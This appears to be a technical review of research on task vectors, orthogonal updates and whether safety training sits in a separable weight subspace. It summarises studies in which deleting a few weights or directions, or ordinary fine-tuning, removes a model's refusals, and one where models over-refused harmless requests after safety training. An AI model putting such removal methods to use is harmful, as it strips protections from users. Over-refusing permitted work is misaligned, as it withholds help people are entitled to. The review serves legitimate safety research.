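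These gains don't show that the angle between updates was responsible. OrthoReg also controls the length of each update, and it seems to have made the separate models worse at their own tasks. The share of single-task accuracy that remained after the updates were added rose from 89.2% to 100.1%, but part of that rise came from lower single-task accuracy. Together with the accuracies after addition, these shares imply that the separate models averaged roughly 94% without the penalty and 88% with it.

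The theoretical argument for OrthoReg also relies on the strong assumption that the gradient on each of task t's inputs points in nearly the same direction as τ_t. The paper uses this assumption to get from orthogonal updates to τ_jᵀJ(x) = 0. In the two-weight example, each gradient is 45° away from τ_t, and the interference is large. Even if the cosine between J(x) and τ_t were 0.99, an update orthogonal to τ_t could have a cosine of up to 0.14 with J(x). The paper also assumes that reducing the loss moves the output in the same direction on every input, but in a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, it raises the output on half the inputs and lowers it on the rest.

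### The argument from evenly spread inputs

Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026) make the most direct argument that orthogonal updates affect behaviour separately, in *Knowledge is Not Enough*. They trained Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-7B on a set of documents, then used reinforcement learning to train it to answer questions from memory. The document and reinforcement learning updates had an average cosine similarity of about −0.002. Results were similar in two other settings. By comparison, two updates from different sets of documents had a cosine similarity of 0.031.

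To explain why this should keep knowledge and skill apart, they consider a layer that receives an input h. Let A be the knowledge update to its weights and B the skill update, so that the two updates add Ah and Bh to the layer's output. The average inner product of these two signals is

E⟨Ah, Bh⟩ = tr(AᵀBΣ), where Σ = E[hhᵀ]

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, Σ is σ² times the identity matrix, and the right-hand side becomes σ²⟨A, B⟩. Orthogonal updates then produce signals that are orthogonal on average. The paper adds that in high dimensions the result for almost every individual input should be close to this average.

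The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on how the inputs are distributed. Take A = diag(1, 1) and B = diag(1, −1), the matrices with those numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Their inner product is 1 − 1 = 0. On the input (1, 0), both produce (1, 0). On (0, 1), A produces (0, 1) and B produces (0, −1). If the two inputs are equally common, the average inner product of the outputs is zero. If 90% of the inputs are (1, 0) and the rest are (0, 1), it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

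Tang, Wang and Zhang justify the assumption of even spread by the normalisation inside transformers. Normalisation gives the entries of each input a standard mean and variance, but it does not make different entries vary independently across inputs. In *Unmerge*, a study of how to make models forget chosen data, Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) found a very uneven spread. At every layer, the activations for the data to be forgotten lay within a space spanned by a handful of dominant directions.

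Even when inputs are perfectly spread, low-rank updates that are orthogonal as matrices can interfere on individual inputs. In the diagonal example with equally common inputs, the average is zero only because the signals point the same way on one input and opposite ways on the other. This can happen in high dimensions too. Two rank-one updates with the same output direction and perpendicular input directions are orthogonal in any number of dimensions, but their signals are parallel or opposite whenever both are nonzero. If two updates share r output directions, their signals will typically have a cosine of around 1/√r, or 0.25 for r = 16.

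A more basic problem is that weight disentanglement requires the skill update to have no effect on the other task's inputs, not just an effect orthogonal to the knowledge signal. With evenly spread inputs, the average squared size of the skill signal is σ²‖B‖², whatever A is, so the skill update changes the layer's output as much on other tasks as on its own. The model's behaviour would stay the same only if later layers ignored that change, and the derivation does not establish that they do.

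The paper's own experiments illustrate this. Adding the skill update to models that had learned new documents raised accuracy from 39.7% to 56.9% on questions about short passages, asked without showing the passage. It also raised the success rate on using unfamiliar software tools from 21.9% to 32.2%. The method can produce these gains only because the skill update changes the model's answers about the new material, so the two updates are not disentangled, even though they are nearly orthogonal.

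The order of training also mattered. On a set of long documents, fine-tuning alone gave 32.9% accuracy, and adding the skill update afterwards gave 44.6%. Fine-tuning a model that already had the skill gave only 30.3%, so learning the new documents seems to have removed the benefit. The near-zero cosines came from document updates trained from the base model, and an update trained on top of the skill may have pointed in a different direction. Near-orthogonality between two separately trained updates evidently doesn't guarantee that training on the data for one will preserve the other.

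### Whether orthogonal LoRA adapters combine cleanly

LoRA updates, also known as adapters, tend to be nearly orthogonal by default. LoRA training usually starts with B at zero and A filled with random numbers, so early updates respond to only r random input directions out of d. *Mostly Reading* (2026) points out that two adapters with independent random starts would have a cosine of about r/d even if they received identical gradients. In its experiments, which trained a separate adapter for each document, that baseline was 0.0018, and the measured average over 11,175 pairs was 0.0066. Two adapters could therefore learn the same thing from the same data, affect the same inputs, and still look almost orthogonal.

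*Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) provides some evidence that making adapters more orthogonal helps. It modified existing LoRA adapters without using any training data, and the merged models became more accurate as orthogonality increased. It imposed orthogonality on the A matrices and the B matrices separately, which is stricter than requiring the products BA to be orthogonal and could explain part of the benefit. If two adapters have orthogonal A matrices, the second produces no output for an input that lies entirely along the first's input directions. This is much closer to the condition for disentanglement than a zero cosine is.

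Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging result with the image generator SDXL. In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, they trained 30 adapters, each on a particular object, and combined them in pairs. In each pair, the two adapters write to different halves of a layer's output coordinates, chosen at random. Their signals are therefore exactly orthogonal on every input, which is a stronger guarantee than the argument from evenly spread inputs gives.

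Discarding half of each adapter's output might itself change the pictures, so Zhang and colleagues included a control in which each adapter also lost a random half but the halves could overlap. Five people judged which images better represented both objects. They preferred images made by simply adding the adapters over those from the orthogonal method in 81.3% of cases, and over those from the control in 84.0%. They were almost evenly split between the orthogonal method and the control, at 52.7% to 47.3%. Images from all three methods were also very similar on an automatic measure of content. Discarding output had made the images worse, and orthogonality had done almost nothing to keep the two objects distinct.

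The evidence on merging is mixed, and the two experiments used different models and measures of success. The image experiment tests orthogonality more cleanly because its control isolates the effect. But it examines combining concepts and does not test whether subtracting an adapter has side effects.

### When negation provably works

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, proved conditions for negation in a one-layer transformer. Each task in their model is a yes-or-no question, and the answer depends on whether a certain pattern or its opposite appears more often in the input. Let ρ be the inner product of the patterns for two tasks. The tasks are irrelevant to each other if ρ = 0, aligned if ρ is positive and contradictory if it is negative. The edited model is

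θ = θ₀ + τ₁ + λτ₂

The aim is to make the model fail at task 2 while keeping its performance on task 1. The model has both updates at λ = 1. Setting λ = 0 removes τ₂ completely, and a negative λ subtracts more than training added.

For irrelevant tasks, any λ ≤ 0 makes the model fail at task 2. The bound on the task 1 loss grows in proportion to |λ|, so subtracting heavily can still harm performance on that task. For contradictory tasks, negation works within a limited range of strengths. For aligned tasks, the theorem guarantees forgetting only if the alignment is not too strong, and only for small, non-negative λ.

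Li and colleagues illustrated this with coloured digits. A model had to decide whether a digit was odd or even, and colour gave a hint that could be absent, the same or reversed in the second dataset. They chose the λ that gave the largest gap between the two accuracies:

| Relation between the tasks | Best λ | Accuracy on the task to keep | Accuracy on the task to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | −0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
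| Aligned | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Contradictory | −1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |

With irrelevant tasks, the model could only guess on the task it was meant to forget and lost less than a point on the other. With aligned tasks, no strength made it forget one task and keep the other. It scored 5.0% in the last row because it was applying the first task's colour rule to data in which the rule was reversed. A model that had simply lost the skill would score about 50%.

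In this simplified transformer, the angle between updates would be informative, because each update points mainly along its own task's pattern. The theorem's guarantee depends on the structure of the data, in which each task has one pattern and everything else in the input is orthogonal to it. Nobody knows the patterns behind flattery or mathematical skill in a large language model, or whether either has only one. For real networks, Li and colleagues estimate how two tasks are related by correlating the fine-tuned models' outputs on test data, so they too have to measure behaviour.

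In *Task Vector Bases*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) prove a bound for negation that assumes the task vectors are nearly orthogonal. The theorem also assumes that the loss changes little, so orthogonality alone does not guarantee the bound.

*Unmerge* designs the edit so that its effect depends on the input. It starts from a model trained on both the data to forget and the data to retain, and learns which part of the combined update to subtract. This part must match the combined update on activations from the data to forget, but have little effect on activations from the data to retain. The method also limits the size of the subtracted part. Tang, Tan and Khanna prove bounds, measured in the activations, on how much knowledge remains and how much damage the edit does, and apply the method to a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Comparing the activations also shows at which layers the two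 kinds of data overlap and forgetting becomes difficult.

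## Whether safety training occupies a small subspace of its own

Many methods for protecting a model's safety assume that safety training uses only a small part of weight space. *LSSF* (2026), for example, repairs fine-tuned models by adding back the low-rank part of a safety update, on the grounds that this part forms a stable subspace isolated from the model's general capabilities. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also bases a defence on a "safety-sensitive subspace". If safety has its own subspace, an edit confined to it could remove a model's refusals without damaging its other abilities.

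The idea of a safety subspace combines three claims:

- Low rank: the update from safety training acts along only a few directions.
- Concentration: safe behaviour depends heavily on a few weights or directions, so a small change to them can break it.
- Exclusivity: those directions serve nothing else.

Safety would be separable from capability only if the subspace it occupies were exclusive, meaning that capabilities did not also depend on it. Suppose a model's refusals and its mathematical ability both depend on the same direction in one layer. A rank-one update along that direction could switch off refusals, but it would also damage the model's mathematics. The claims of low rank and concentration would both hold in this case, even though safety had no subspace of its own.

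### Low-rank safety gradients

The gradient on a set of examples gives the direction of the first small step of training on them. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, measured how concentrated this gradient is for refusals, using the share of its squared strength that lies in its k strongest directions:

share(k) = (σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

The four models have 7 or 8 billion weights each, and their weight matrices have thousands of directions. The 20 strongest directions held 86% of the squared strength in Llama 2, 92% in Llama 3.1, 94% in Mistral and 95% in Qwen2.5.

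Some of this concentration would appear for any short text. For a single example, the gradient with respect to a weight matrix W is

∇_W loss = Σ_t δ_t h_tᵀ

Here h_t is the matrix's input at token t (a word or part of a word), and δ_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output at that token. Each token adds a rank-one term, so the gradient from a 40-token example has a rank of at most 40. The refusal that Zhang and colleagues selected is two short sentences in reply to a one-line question about bypassing security checks. A cooking tip of the same length would also have a low-rank gradient, because the number of tokens limits the rank whatever the topic.

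They also compared the main directions of the gradient from one refusal with those of the average gradient over a set of refusals. The subspace overlap was between 0.75 and 0.94, which they take as a sign that different refusals push the model in almost the same direction. But the set contained 256 examples, whose gradients can together span thousands of directions. A high overlap is likely by chance unless the comparison keeps only the strongest of these directions.

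*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, while utility gradients, which come from training on useful tasks, span a broader one. This comparison is better evidence that safety is unusual, although answers to useful tasks also tend to be longer than refusals, which could explain some of the difference.

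The same paper contains evidence against exclusivity, because it found that the two subspaces are often negatively correlated. Let g_s be the safety gradient and g_u the utility gradient. A small training step of size η on the useful task changes the safety loss by about

−η ⟨g_s, g_u⟩

If safety had directions of its own, the inner product of the safety gradient and the task gradient would be zero. When it is negative, learning the useful task raises the safety loss and makes the model less safe.

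The proposed remedy removes from each training gradient the components that conflict with the safety subspace. Models trained this way kept their performance on the new task and nearly all of their original safety. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) does the reverse, estimating a low-rank subspace from gradients on general-capability data and removing the part of each safety gradient that lies within it. This improved the trade-off between safety and utility under several training methods, which implies that the safety gradients were not already orthogonal to the general-capability subspace.

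Both remedies show that new training can avoid directions that matter for something else. This does not establish that the directions safety depends on are used only for safety, because a model may be able to learn a new task without them even if its existing skills use them heavily.

### Deleting the weights behind refusals

To find out what existing skills depend on, one can delete weights and test the model. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, did this with Llama 2 Chat, a chat model that Meta released in 2023. They gave each weight an importance score,

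I(W_ij) = E |W_ij · ∂loss/∂W_ij|

which estimates how much the loss would change if that weight were zero. They computed the score once on refusals of harmful requests and once on answers to ordinary instructions. Then they deleted the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers.

Deleting fewer than 3% of the weights made the model comply with nearly all harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six standard tests of reading and reasoning stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. Wei and colleagues call this loss mild, but random guessing would score about 37.5%, since three tests offer two choices and three offer four. A fall to 50% would therefore remove about two fifths of the model's advantage over guessing.

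A second version of the experiment deleted directions instead of individual weights, and it gives the best evidence for exclusivity. For each matrix W, Wei and colleagues found the output directions that carry most of the signal when the model refuses, and those that carry most of it when the model answers ordinary instructions. With Π_s and Π_u as the projections onto these two sets, they subtracted

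ΔW = (I − Π_u) Π_s W

The factor Π_s W is the part of the matrix that matters most for refusals, and (I − Π_u) removes the part along the main directions for ordinary answers. With six refusal directions and 96 ordinary directions, out of 4,096, the edited model complied with 71% of plain harmful requests and 97% of harmful requests with a suffix designed to defeat refusals. Accuracy on the six tests was still 58%.

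The edit works only because it leaves intact the directions that ordinary answers use. When Wei and colleagues deleted the single most important refusal direction in each matrix without protecting those directions, accuracy fell to 38%, about the level of guessing. Deleting the individual weights with the highest refusal scores lowered it to about 35%. These drops make sense because a model has to understand a request and write a coherent reply in order to refuse it. Most of what refusals depend on is therefore shared with other abilities. Wei and colleagues isolated a small remainder that refusals depend on and the six tests do not, but those tests include no mathematics or programming.

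The weights and directions that mattered most for refusals overlapped more with those for ordinary answers in the attention layers, which move information between tokens, than in the MLP layers, which process each token separately.

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals without changing the weights they depend on. Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest refusal scores and fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions, which is known to weaken safety. With ten training examples, freezing 67% of the weights cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 53% to 23%. With 100 examples, the share fell only from 94% to 89%. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. Safety still appears concentrated, since a small deletion breaks refusals, but freezing the sensitive weights did little to preserve refusals when the model was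 fine-tuned on 100 examples.

### Safety updates and the model's original weights

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make a direct geometric argument that safety can be separate from capability. They trained three models to refuse, using 4,000 jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around a model's safeguards) paired with safe answers. They ran this training once by changing all the weights and once with LoRA. In the table, jailbreak success is the share of prompts from a separate test set that got a harmful answer. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition math problems, and MMLU is a four-choice test of general knowledge.

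| Model | Safety training | Jailbreak success | MATH-500 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None added | 40.05% | 71.2% | 70.4% |
| | All weights | 0.05% | 60.4% | 67.2% |
| | LoRA | 7.80% | 70.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 18.30% | 45.8% | 54.5% |
| | All weights | 0.05% | 32.6% | 9.3% |
| | LoRA | 0.45% | 45.6% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | None added | 56.70% | 10.0% | 56.8% |
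| | All weights | 0.00% | 0.4% | 6.3% |
| | LoRA | 7.15% | 12.6% | 53.4% |

LoRA made all three models much safer with little loss of mathematical ability. Full fine-tuning made them slightly safer still but damaged their performance much more. Adding 12,000 general-purpose examples to the full fine-tuning data restored Llama's MMLU score but raised the jailbreak success rate back up to 15.3%.

At least some of this damage came from refusals rather than lost capability. Guessing on MMLU would score 25%, so Llama's score of 9.3% means that it often gave no usable answer. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found that the models trained in full frequently refused harmless requests. Training had made the disposition to refuse too broad, and the benchmarks counted refusals as wrong answers. A drop in a capability score after a change to a disposition can therefore overstate how closely capabilities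 and dispositions are entangled.

LoRA's advantage was smaller under direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With safety data alone, Qwen did better at mathematics after LoRA than after full fine-tuning (71.6% against 66.4%), but more jailbreaks still worked (29.4% against 15.95%). Here LoRA may have preserved mathematical ability partly because it improved safety less.

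To explain the difference, Mou and colleagues compared each safety update with the weights it modified. They took the eight strongest input directions of the update and of the original matrix, and computed the cosine between each direction in one set and each in the other. The largest cosine was typically below 0.1 for LoRA updates and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA places safety in a subspace nearly orthogonal to the one the model's existing abilities use, so the two don't interfere.

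A value below 0.1 is close to what random directions would give. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.016. Llama 3.1 has more than 200 weight matrices with 64 pairs of directions each, so the largest cosine among random directions would be about 0.06. LoRA's input directions also start out random, so every LoRA update begins with a low overlap with the original weights, regardless of what the model later learns.

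The random start can't be the full explanation, though. Mou and colleagues also trained LoRA updates for Llama 3.1 on finance and on programming. These overlapped more with the original weights than the safety update did and hurt general performance more. Learning to refuse seems to require less change along the model's main directions than learning a new subject does.

A bigger problem is that eight directions are very few. A weight matrix with thousands of directions can support many abilities through its weaker ones. Suppose the original matrix is diag(10, 1), which multiplies the first input by 10 and the second by 1. Its strongest input direction is (1, 0). The update diag(0, −1) acts only on the direction (0, 1), so its cosine with the strongest direction is zero. But adding the update gives diag(10, 0), so the second input no longer affects the layer's output, and any ability that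 relied on it is lost. Mou and colleagues found that the cosines stayed close to zero when they compared up to 20 directions of higher-rank LoRA updates, but this still leaves out most of each matrix.

Their measurements of activations are more convincing. They gave the models 400 harmless and jailbreak prompts and recorded how far safety training had moved the activations at the last token. Compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA moved the activations less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks, which is close to weight disentanglement. In most layers, LoRA's updates were also longer than those from full fine-tuning, so it did not preserve the models' abilities simply by changing the weights less.

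The results show that a low-rank update can add refusals to a finished model with few side effects, but not that ordinary safety training works this way. Full fine-tuning on the same examples produced overlaps above 0.4, so the separation depends on the training method rather than on safety itself. Subtracting an added LoRA update also restores the original weights exactly. A developer has no such separate update to subtract if the model acquired the disposition they want to remove along with much else in one long training run.

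### Safety updates and other updates

Ponkshe and colleagues make the main case that safety training does not occupy a subspace of its own. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights, and compared the update from safety training with updates from later fine-tuning on either useful data (20,000 mathematics problems) or harmful data (4,000 unsafe answers). They measured mathematical ability by accuracy on school word problems. To measure harmfulness, they had another model score answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful.

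In their first experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues projected the weight updates from later harmful training and mathematics training onto the main output directions of the alignment update (from base model to aligned model). The share of each update's energy that lay along these directions was about the same for both, and it grew in proportion to the number of directions kept. Random directions gave about the same shares. If the alignment directions were specific to safety, the harmful update should have been mostly along them and the mathematics update mostly elsewhere.

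They then added the projected updates to the aligned models and tested the resulting models. The table gives the scores for three of the models when the projection kept a quarter of the directions, along with the two random controls.

| Model and measure | Before fine-tuning | Strongest alignment directions | Random choice of alignment directions | Random matrix | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
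| Llama 3.2 1B, mathematics | 13% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 36% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, harmfulness | 2.80 | 3.29 | 3.11 | 3.05 | 4.07 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 74% | 74% | 75% | 75% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harmfulness | 1.30 | 1.56 | 1.44 | 1.40 | 2.12 |
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 20% | 24% | 23% | 23% | 30% |
| Llama 2 7B, harmfulness | 1.74 | 2.34 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 3.41 |

In Llama 3.2 1B, steps along the strongest alignment directions made mathematics training more effective and harmful training more harmful than steps along random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strongly influence behaviour in general and have no special connection to safety.

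The two 7-billion-parameter models fit that conclusion less well. In Llama 2, the strongest directions accounted for 36% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 10% for randomly chosen directions, and 40% of the gain in mathematics, compared with 30%. In Qwen2.5 7B, they accounted for more of the rise in harmfulness than the controls did, but none of the gain in mathematics. These comparisons are rough because the models gained only seven to ten points in mathematics and the scores are rounded to whole points. The alignment directions could still be somewhat more important for safety than for mathematics.

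The results are clearer for a very small subspace. When the projection kept only the strongest 1% of directions, both scores stayed near their starting values in every model. In Llama 2, harmfulness rose from 1.74 to 1.81, while the whole update raised it to 3.41. The few strongest directions of the alignment update therefore account for little of the damage from harmful training.

The second experiment tested whether a developer could filter harm out of an update that also contains something useful. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful answers. In Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the mathematics score from 74% to 81% and the harmfulness score from 1.30 to 1.96. They then removed the part of the update along the main alignment directions. As they removed more directions, both scores fell. Removing the alignment directions reduced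 harmfulness at a similar rate to removing random directions but reduced the mathematics score more sharply, so it would have been a worse defence.

MMLU scores in two of the Qwen models stayed within about a point across all the projections, so incoherence does not explain the drop in harmfulness scores. Refusing everything does not explain it either, because the models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless prompts. Projecting one layer at a time, at ten different depths, did not improve the separation.

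The third experiment compared the main directions of each pair of updates, without assuming that the alignment update defines the safety subspace. Harmful training undoes alignment, so if safety had a subspace of its own, the harmful and alignment updates should share it. All the pairs overlapped more than random subspaces would. But the harmful and useful updates overlapped most, and the overlap between the harmful and alignment updates was not the largest in any layer of any of the five models.

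Differences in how the updates were trained, unrelated to safety, could explain this result. The harmful and useful updates start from the same aligned checkpoint and come from short training runs with the same settings, while the alignment update comes from a much longer process at Meta or Alibaba. To reduce such differences, Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own safety update, which they made by training base models only on safe answers. This time the useful and safety updates overlapped most, and far more than the harmful and safety updates did. A shared starting point can't explain that overlap, since the two began from different checkpoints.

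The repeat also has a weakness, because training on safe answers did not make the models very safe. It lowered the base Llama 2 model's harmfulness score from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's own aligned version scored 1.74. A weak safety update may not show where strong safety training would act. Ponkshe and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B with direct preference optimisation instead and found the same pattern.

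High overlap also doesn't rule out a small safety-specific part. The overlap measure averages over all the directions it compares, so if it compares 1,000 directions from each update, 20 directions that belong to safety alone can change the result by at most 0.02. Ponkshe and colleagues varied how many directions they included, which would reveal such a group if its directions were among the strongest. A weaker group, like the six directions per matrix that Wei and colleagues deleted, could go unnoticed.

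### The same question in activations

The fourth experiment looked at the model's activations instead of its weights. Ponkshe and colleagues collected activations for 5,000 mathematics prompts and for two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. In some cases, the activations for the two harmful sets overlapped less with each other than with those for mathematics, the opposite of what we would expect if harmful prompts activated a region of their own. Replacing the mathematics prompts with harmless prompts from a dataset about refusals did not change the conclusion.

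Other researchers have found clear safety directions in activations. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined how safety training shifts activations in Llama 3 8B and found one dominant direction that governs refusals and several smaller ones for distinct features. Wei and colleagues found that more than half of the attention heads in Llama 2 Chat could distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy.

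These findings are compatible because two sets of activations can span the same subspace and still be separable by a classifier. Suppose both sets vary along the same 100 directions, but their averages are far apart along one of them. Their subspace overlap is 1, yet a classifier using that one direction can separate them perfectly. The overlap experiment therefore rules out separate subspaces for harmful and harmless prompts, but not a single direction that distinguishes them.

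Ponkshe and colleagues accept that adding or removing such a direction can control refusals. They object that this works for one model at one stage of training, and doesn't prove that the direction is specific to safety or stays in place when the weights change. Wei and colleagues provide some support for this caution. They found that deleting the attention heads most useful for identifying harmful instructions isolated safety less well than deleting weights chosen by their importance scores. A part of the network can therefore carry information about harm without being what makes the model refuse.

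### How the results fit together

Much of the disagreement arises because Mou and colleagues compare a safety update with the original weights, while Ponkshe and colleagues compare it with other updates. A safety update can be orthogonal to the strongest directions of the original weights and still overlap heavily with other updates. For example, if the strongest direction of the original matrix is (1, 0, 0), and safety training and mathematics training both act along (0, 1, 0), the safety update is orthogonal to that strongest direction and parallel to the mathematics update.

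A finding by Hu and colleagues gives some reason to expect this pattern in real models. They found that a LoRA update in GPT-3 amplified directions that were present in the pretrained matrix but not among its strongest. If fine-tuning generally works this way, updates for very different purposes would amplify the same weaker directions instead of the model's main ones.

The studies also differ in that Mou and colleagues use each matrix's input directions, while Ponkshe and colleagues use its output directions. Two updates can overlap completely in their output directions even when they respond to different inputs and need not affect each other's tasks. Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments with projected updates have the same limitation, because removing an output direction removes everything an update writes along it, for both harmful and useful inputs. A method that also selected by input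 might separate an update's effects on harmful inputs from its effects on useful ones where theirs could not.

The studies also measure different capabilities. Ponkshe and colleagues measure the mathematical ability that a model gains from new fine-tuning, and their projections reduce that gain while leaving general knowledge on MMLU intact. Wei and colleagues and Mou and colleagues measure abilities that the model already had. Someone who wants to remove a disposition cares mostly about those existing abilities, so the overlap between a safety update and a new mathematics update is only indirect evidence of how much removal would harm them.

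The direct evidence suggests that safety training occupies a subspace that is at most partly its own. A few directions matter much more for refusals than for the tests that Wei and colleagues used, but refusals also rely on weights that nearly all other abilities depend on. Because safety and utility gradients are negatively correlated, ordinary fine-tuning also affects safety by default.

All of these experiments used models with at most 13 billion weights, apart from some training runs in *Safety at One Shot*, and most treated safety as the refusal of harmful requests. Ponkshe and colleagues used mathematics as the main useful task. Mathematics problems look very unlike harmful requests, while a subject such as chemistry or computer security would share vocabulary and knowledge with such requests and could overlap with safety differently. The methods are also linear, meaning they look for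 fixed directions that belong to safety for every input. A network could instead use the same directions for refusals and mathematics, with the rest of the input determining which behaviour they produce. Ponkshe and colleagues leave such nonlinear structure to future work.

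## How later fine-tuning overwrites safety training

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, used LoRA to train four chat models on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful test requests that received an unsafe answer rose from 0% to 23.7% in Llama 2 7B, from 1.4% to 11.7% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 47.8% to 82.5% in a Mistral model that was already unsafe. By contrast, some misbehaviour that researchers plant in models survives further training.

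The loss of refusals is puzzling if they depend on a few sensitive directions in weight space, even if those directions also affect other behavior. In a model with n weights, a random update has only about d/n of its squared length along any d fixed directions. With 1,000 sensitive directions and 7 billion weights, that is one part in seven million. An update from training on mathematics isn't random, but one might expect it to miss the sensitive directions almost as completely as a random update would, because mathematics has so little to do with refusing harmful requests.

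Springer and colleagues proposed an explanation in February 2026, arguing that training can start at right angles to the sensitive directions and then turn towards them. If so, starting at right angles doesn't prevent overwriting, in which a model loses a trained disposition because later training changes the weights that disposition depends on.

### How the path of training bends

Springer and colleagues measure a safe behaviour by the average log-probability that the model assigns to ideal answers, and the damage to it by how far this average falls. They assume that the original model already produces ideal answers with exactly the right probabilities. The damage then equals the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence starts at zero and can't be negative, so its slope at the starting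 point is zero. For a small update Δ, the damage is therefore approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix for safe answers. Moving a distance s along an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue λ causes damage of about ½λs², so the behaviour is most sensitive to updates along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.

Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

- Low-rank sensitivity: a few directions account for nearly all of F, and each has an eigenvalue of at least λ.
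- Initial orthogonality: the new task's gradient g has almost no component along those directions, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε, where P projects onto them.
- Curvature coupling: as the model moves, the gradient turns towards those directions, so ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the new task's loss.

The argument treats training as a continuous path on which the weights always move against the gradient. After a short time t, the weights have moved by −tg and the gradient has changed from g to g − tHg. Adding up the movement gives

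θ(t) − θ(0) = −tg + (t²/2)Hg + terms of order t³

The first term describes movement in a straight line, and the second describes how curvature bends the path. The initial update is almost orthogonal to the sensitive directions, so the first term is nearly zero along them, but curvature coupling keeps the second from vanishing. The distance moved along these directions therefore grows as t². The damage is proportional to the square of that distance, so it grows as t⁴.

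### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, both starting at zero, and its safety loss is ½λy². Safety is sensitive to y and ignores x. The new task has the starting gradient g = (−1, 0) and the Hessian H = [[1, c], [c, 1]]. The first step of training changes only x, so it is exactly orthogonal to the sensitive direction. But Hg = (−1, −c), so the path is

(x, y) ≈ (t − t²/2, −ct²/2)

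The model drifts a distance of ct²/2 along the sensitive direction, and the safety loss is

½λ(ct²/2)² = λc²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time multiplies this loss by 16. With λ = 100 and c = 0.5, the loss is about 0.0003 at time 0.1 and 0.005 at time 0.2.

The drift occurs because the new task's loss contains the term cxy. If c were zero, y would never move. While x is zero, changing y doesn't affect this term, but once x has grown, lowering y reduces the loss. With c = 0.5, the loss is lowest at x = 1.33 and y = −0.67, so the best weights for the new task require a change to y even though the first gradient has no y component.

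The fourth-power law holds only early in training. In the exact solution of the example with c = 0.5, doubling the time from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the safety loss by 14, but doubling it from 1 to 2 multiplies the loss by only 5.5. The loss then levels off as y approaches −0.67.

### How much the theory assumes

Real models are not optimally safe, as the Mistral model's 47.8% shows. If a model has room to become safer, its safety loss has a slope at the starting point, so a small training step changes the loss in proportion to t. Early in training, this linear term outweighs the t⁴ term. It can have either sign, so fine-tuning could also make the model safer. Springer and colleagues relax the optimality assumption in an appendix, requiring only that the damage be at least ½ΔᵀFΔ minus an error proportional to ‖Δ‖³. But this still rules out any slope, because with a slope some small step would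 improve safety by more than the error allows.

Initial orthogonality also has to be very nearly exact. If the starting gradient in the example has a component of 0.01 along y, the resulting drift of 0.01t is larger than the drift from curvature until t = 0.04. In the general theorem, the lower bound on the drift is negative, and so uninformative, until t exceeds roughly 2ε√λ_max/γ, where λ_max is F's largest eigenvalue.

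The proof of the fourth-power law also has a gap. The quadratic form is an approximation whose error can be as large as ‖Δ‖³. The update's length grows in proportion to t, so this error can grow with t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t (a hundred times larger at t = 0.01). The error could therefore cancel the damage that the law predicts.

A small change to the example shows how. Let the safety loss be ½λ(y + cx²/2)² instead of ½λy². At the starting point, F is unchanged, the model is still optimal, and all three parts of the condition hold. But the new safety loss is zero along the curve y = −cx²/2, and training happens to move the weights approximately along that curve, so the damage now grows with t⁶ at most.

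In this case the sensitive direction rotates as the weights change. Springer and colleagues consider rotation in another appendix, where the law holds only if the coupling γ exceeds a bound that depends on the speed of rotation. They did not measure γ in any model, because estimating it takes too much computation, and they did not plot damage against training time. They have established a way in which safety can be lost, although they call the loss "structurally inevitable" under their condition.

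### Harmfulness after fine-tuning

Springer and colleagues tested for low-rank sensitivity by examining their approximate Fisher matrix, built from 100 safe answers. Its eigenvalues fell steeply for every type of weight matrix. Some of this concentration was guaranteed, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. The researchers report no comparison with ordinary answers, whose gradients might be just as concentrated.

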